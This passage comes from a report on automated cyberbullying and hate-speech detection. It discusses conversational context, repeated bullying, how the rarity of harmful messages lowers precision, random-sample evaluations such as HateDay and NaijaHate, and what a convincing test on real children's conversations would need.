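Human readers clearly use context, but detectors have not always benefited from it. *Toxicity Detection* tried several methods and found no improvement from context. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) describes another study, apparently the one by Menini and colleagues, in which scores fell sharply when both the detectors and the annotators had context. The test had become harder, since abuse was rarer and swearing less informative, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that context confused the detectors.

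Nouri and colleagues had more success with about 25,000 Reddit comments. Annotators had marked context as critical for a third of the abusive ones, such as "No u", which followed a homophobic insult. The researchers represented each discussion as a network of comments and replies, and combined BERT's representation of each comment with those of its neighbours. This worked better than BERT without context and better than simpler ways of adding context. Their best version had an F1 of 76% and typically used about five comments. Each added layer has roughly 6 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, so using context doesn't require a large language model.

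### Detecting repetition

Even a detector that understands each message in context may miss bullying made up of many small insults. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey, recommends analysing whole sessions, as Yi and Zubiaga do. The Chinese Weibo sessions in *SCCD* (2025) are publicly available. *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025) describes 414 Instagram sessions in which annotators gave each comment a role and a severity score. The researchers planned to release these sessions once their paper was accepted.

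A simple way to detect repetition is to count how many of a sender's messages the detector flags. Suppose one pupil sends 20 harmless messages, while another sends 14 harmless and 6 harmful ones. With the error rates reconstructed from the whole-conversation test, the average number of flags would be:

| Training messages | Harmless pupil | Pupil who bullies |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 2.8 | 6.0 |
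| Llama 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 12.1 |

Counting each sender's flags could make the authentic detector considerably more useful and the Llama detector somewhat more so, but it would hardly help the GPT-4o detector. The calculation treats all harmless senders alike, but a pupil who swears at friends all day might collect more flags than a bully who writes politely.

### What rarity does to precision

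About 30% of the role-play messages are harmful. Suppose instead that only 1% are, so that 10,000 messages contain 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless ones. If each detector kept the error rates from the whole-conversation test, the results would be roughly these:

| Detector | Harmful messages caught (of 100) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on authentic messages | 68 | 1,400 | 5% |
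| Trained on Llama 3.3's messages | 53 | 2,000 | 3% |
| Trained on Grok-2's messages | 71 | 4,800 | 1% |
| Trained on GPT-4o's messages | 73 | 5,400 | 1% |
| GPT-4o used directly | 83 | 1,600 | 5% |

For a child who sends and receives 100 messages a day, the authentic detector would raise about 14 false alarms daily, the Llama detector 20 and the GPT-4o detector 54, so most parents would probably turn off any of them.

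The 1% is an assumption. Precision would be about half as high at the 0.5% that Lu and colleagues found, and about 25% for the authentic detector at the 6.4% in the Discord chat room. The false alarm rates may also differ in real conversations. The harmless role-play messages come from heated arguments, and a detector may raise fewer false alarms on messages about things like weekend plans.

A sensible developer would also raise the cut-off, which would reduce false alarms but let more bullying through. Adjusting only for the lower share of harmful messages would move the cut-off from 50% to about 98%. No one has published how much bullying the Dublin detectors would still catch at that cut-off. In Lu and colleagues' test, the three detectors flagged 1% to 2% of harmless messages but caught only 33% to 60% of the harassment.

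### Tests on random samples of posts

Hate speech researchers have tested detectors on data in which hate speech is as rare as it is in practice. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 240,000 random tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common, depending on the language.

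The researchers measured average precision. They ranked the messages from most to least suspicious and averaged the precision at each hateful one, so the score doesn't depend on a cut-off. Public detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Much of that fall occurs because hateful tweets are rare. A random ranking would score about 0.7% on these tweets, so 9.4% is still well above chance. Confusion between offensive and hateful tweets also contributed. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets ranked highest by the best detector for each sample were offensive but not hateful. Zhang and colleagues removed such messages before testing the detectors trained on PersonaHate.

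The source of the training data can matter even more. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, labelled 30,000 random Nigerian tweets, of which only 0.16% were hateful. A selection of their results shows average precision:

| Detector | Held-out messages from its own dataset | Random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on HateXplain | 84.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained on about 4,000 selected Nigerian tweets | 82.3% | 29.7% |
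| Perspective API | – | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 used directly | – | 3.1% |
| *None: random ranking* | – | 0.2% |

The first two detectors look equally good on their own data, but on random tweets one is almost useless and the other is much better. Their different underlying models may explain a little of this gap. A developer who saw only the first column could not tell which to choose, and a high score on synthetic validation messages is no more informative.

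A result in *HateDay* hints that synthetic training data might help, though neither study was designed to test this. Across the 12 samples, detection was better where research datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no reliable relationship with performance. A generator can write about any group on request, so it could quickly fill gaps in coverage. But this is only a correlation across 12 samples, and covering the right groups wouldn't make the generated messages sound authentic.

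Human moderators can make up for low precision if they have time. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would mean reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. At that rate, a parent monitoring a child's phone would have to read at least one message in ten.

### What a convincing test needs

Researchers should test the detector on whole, real conversations that they haven't used for anything else, including revising the generator's instructions, deciding when to stop training or setting the cut-off. They can set the cut-off using a separate set of real conversations from other children, then run the final test once.

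The conversations should contain bullying at its natural rate, which makes the test large. If one message in 200 is harmful, researchers would need to label about 40,000 messages to find 200 harmful ones, and the margin of error for recall would still be about 7 percentage points either way. They could label fewer by checking every message that any detector flags and a random sample of the rest, then giving the sampled messages more weight. They need the random sample to find bullying that all the detectors miss.

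At least three annotators should read each message in its conversation, and the researchers should report how often the annotators disagree. Young people can explain context that outsiders don't know. In *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024), participants aged 13 to 21 marked which of their own Instagram conversations had made them feel uncomfortable or unsafe. The study only admitted people with at least two such conversations, so researchers could use its messages to test whether a detector recognises bullying, but not to estimate how many false alarms an ordinary teenager would get.

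The results should include the number of false alarms per child per day. They should also include separate scores for each child, since an average can hide a detector's complete failure for some children. The researchers should set the synthetic-only detector and one trained on authentic messages to the same recall before comparing them, since otherwise a detector can look better just because it flags more messages.

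Much of the material for such a test already exists. Research teams keep donated messages in secure storage, and BERT is small enough to run there. If the donors' consent allows it, Kazemi and colleagues could send their trained detectors to one of these teams and get back only the scores, so no child's messages would leave the storage.
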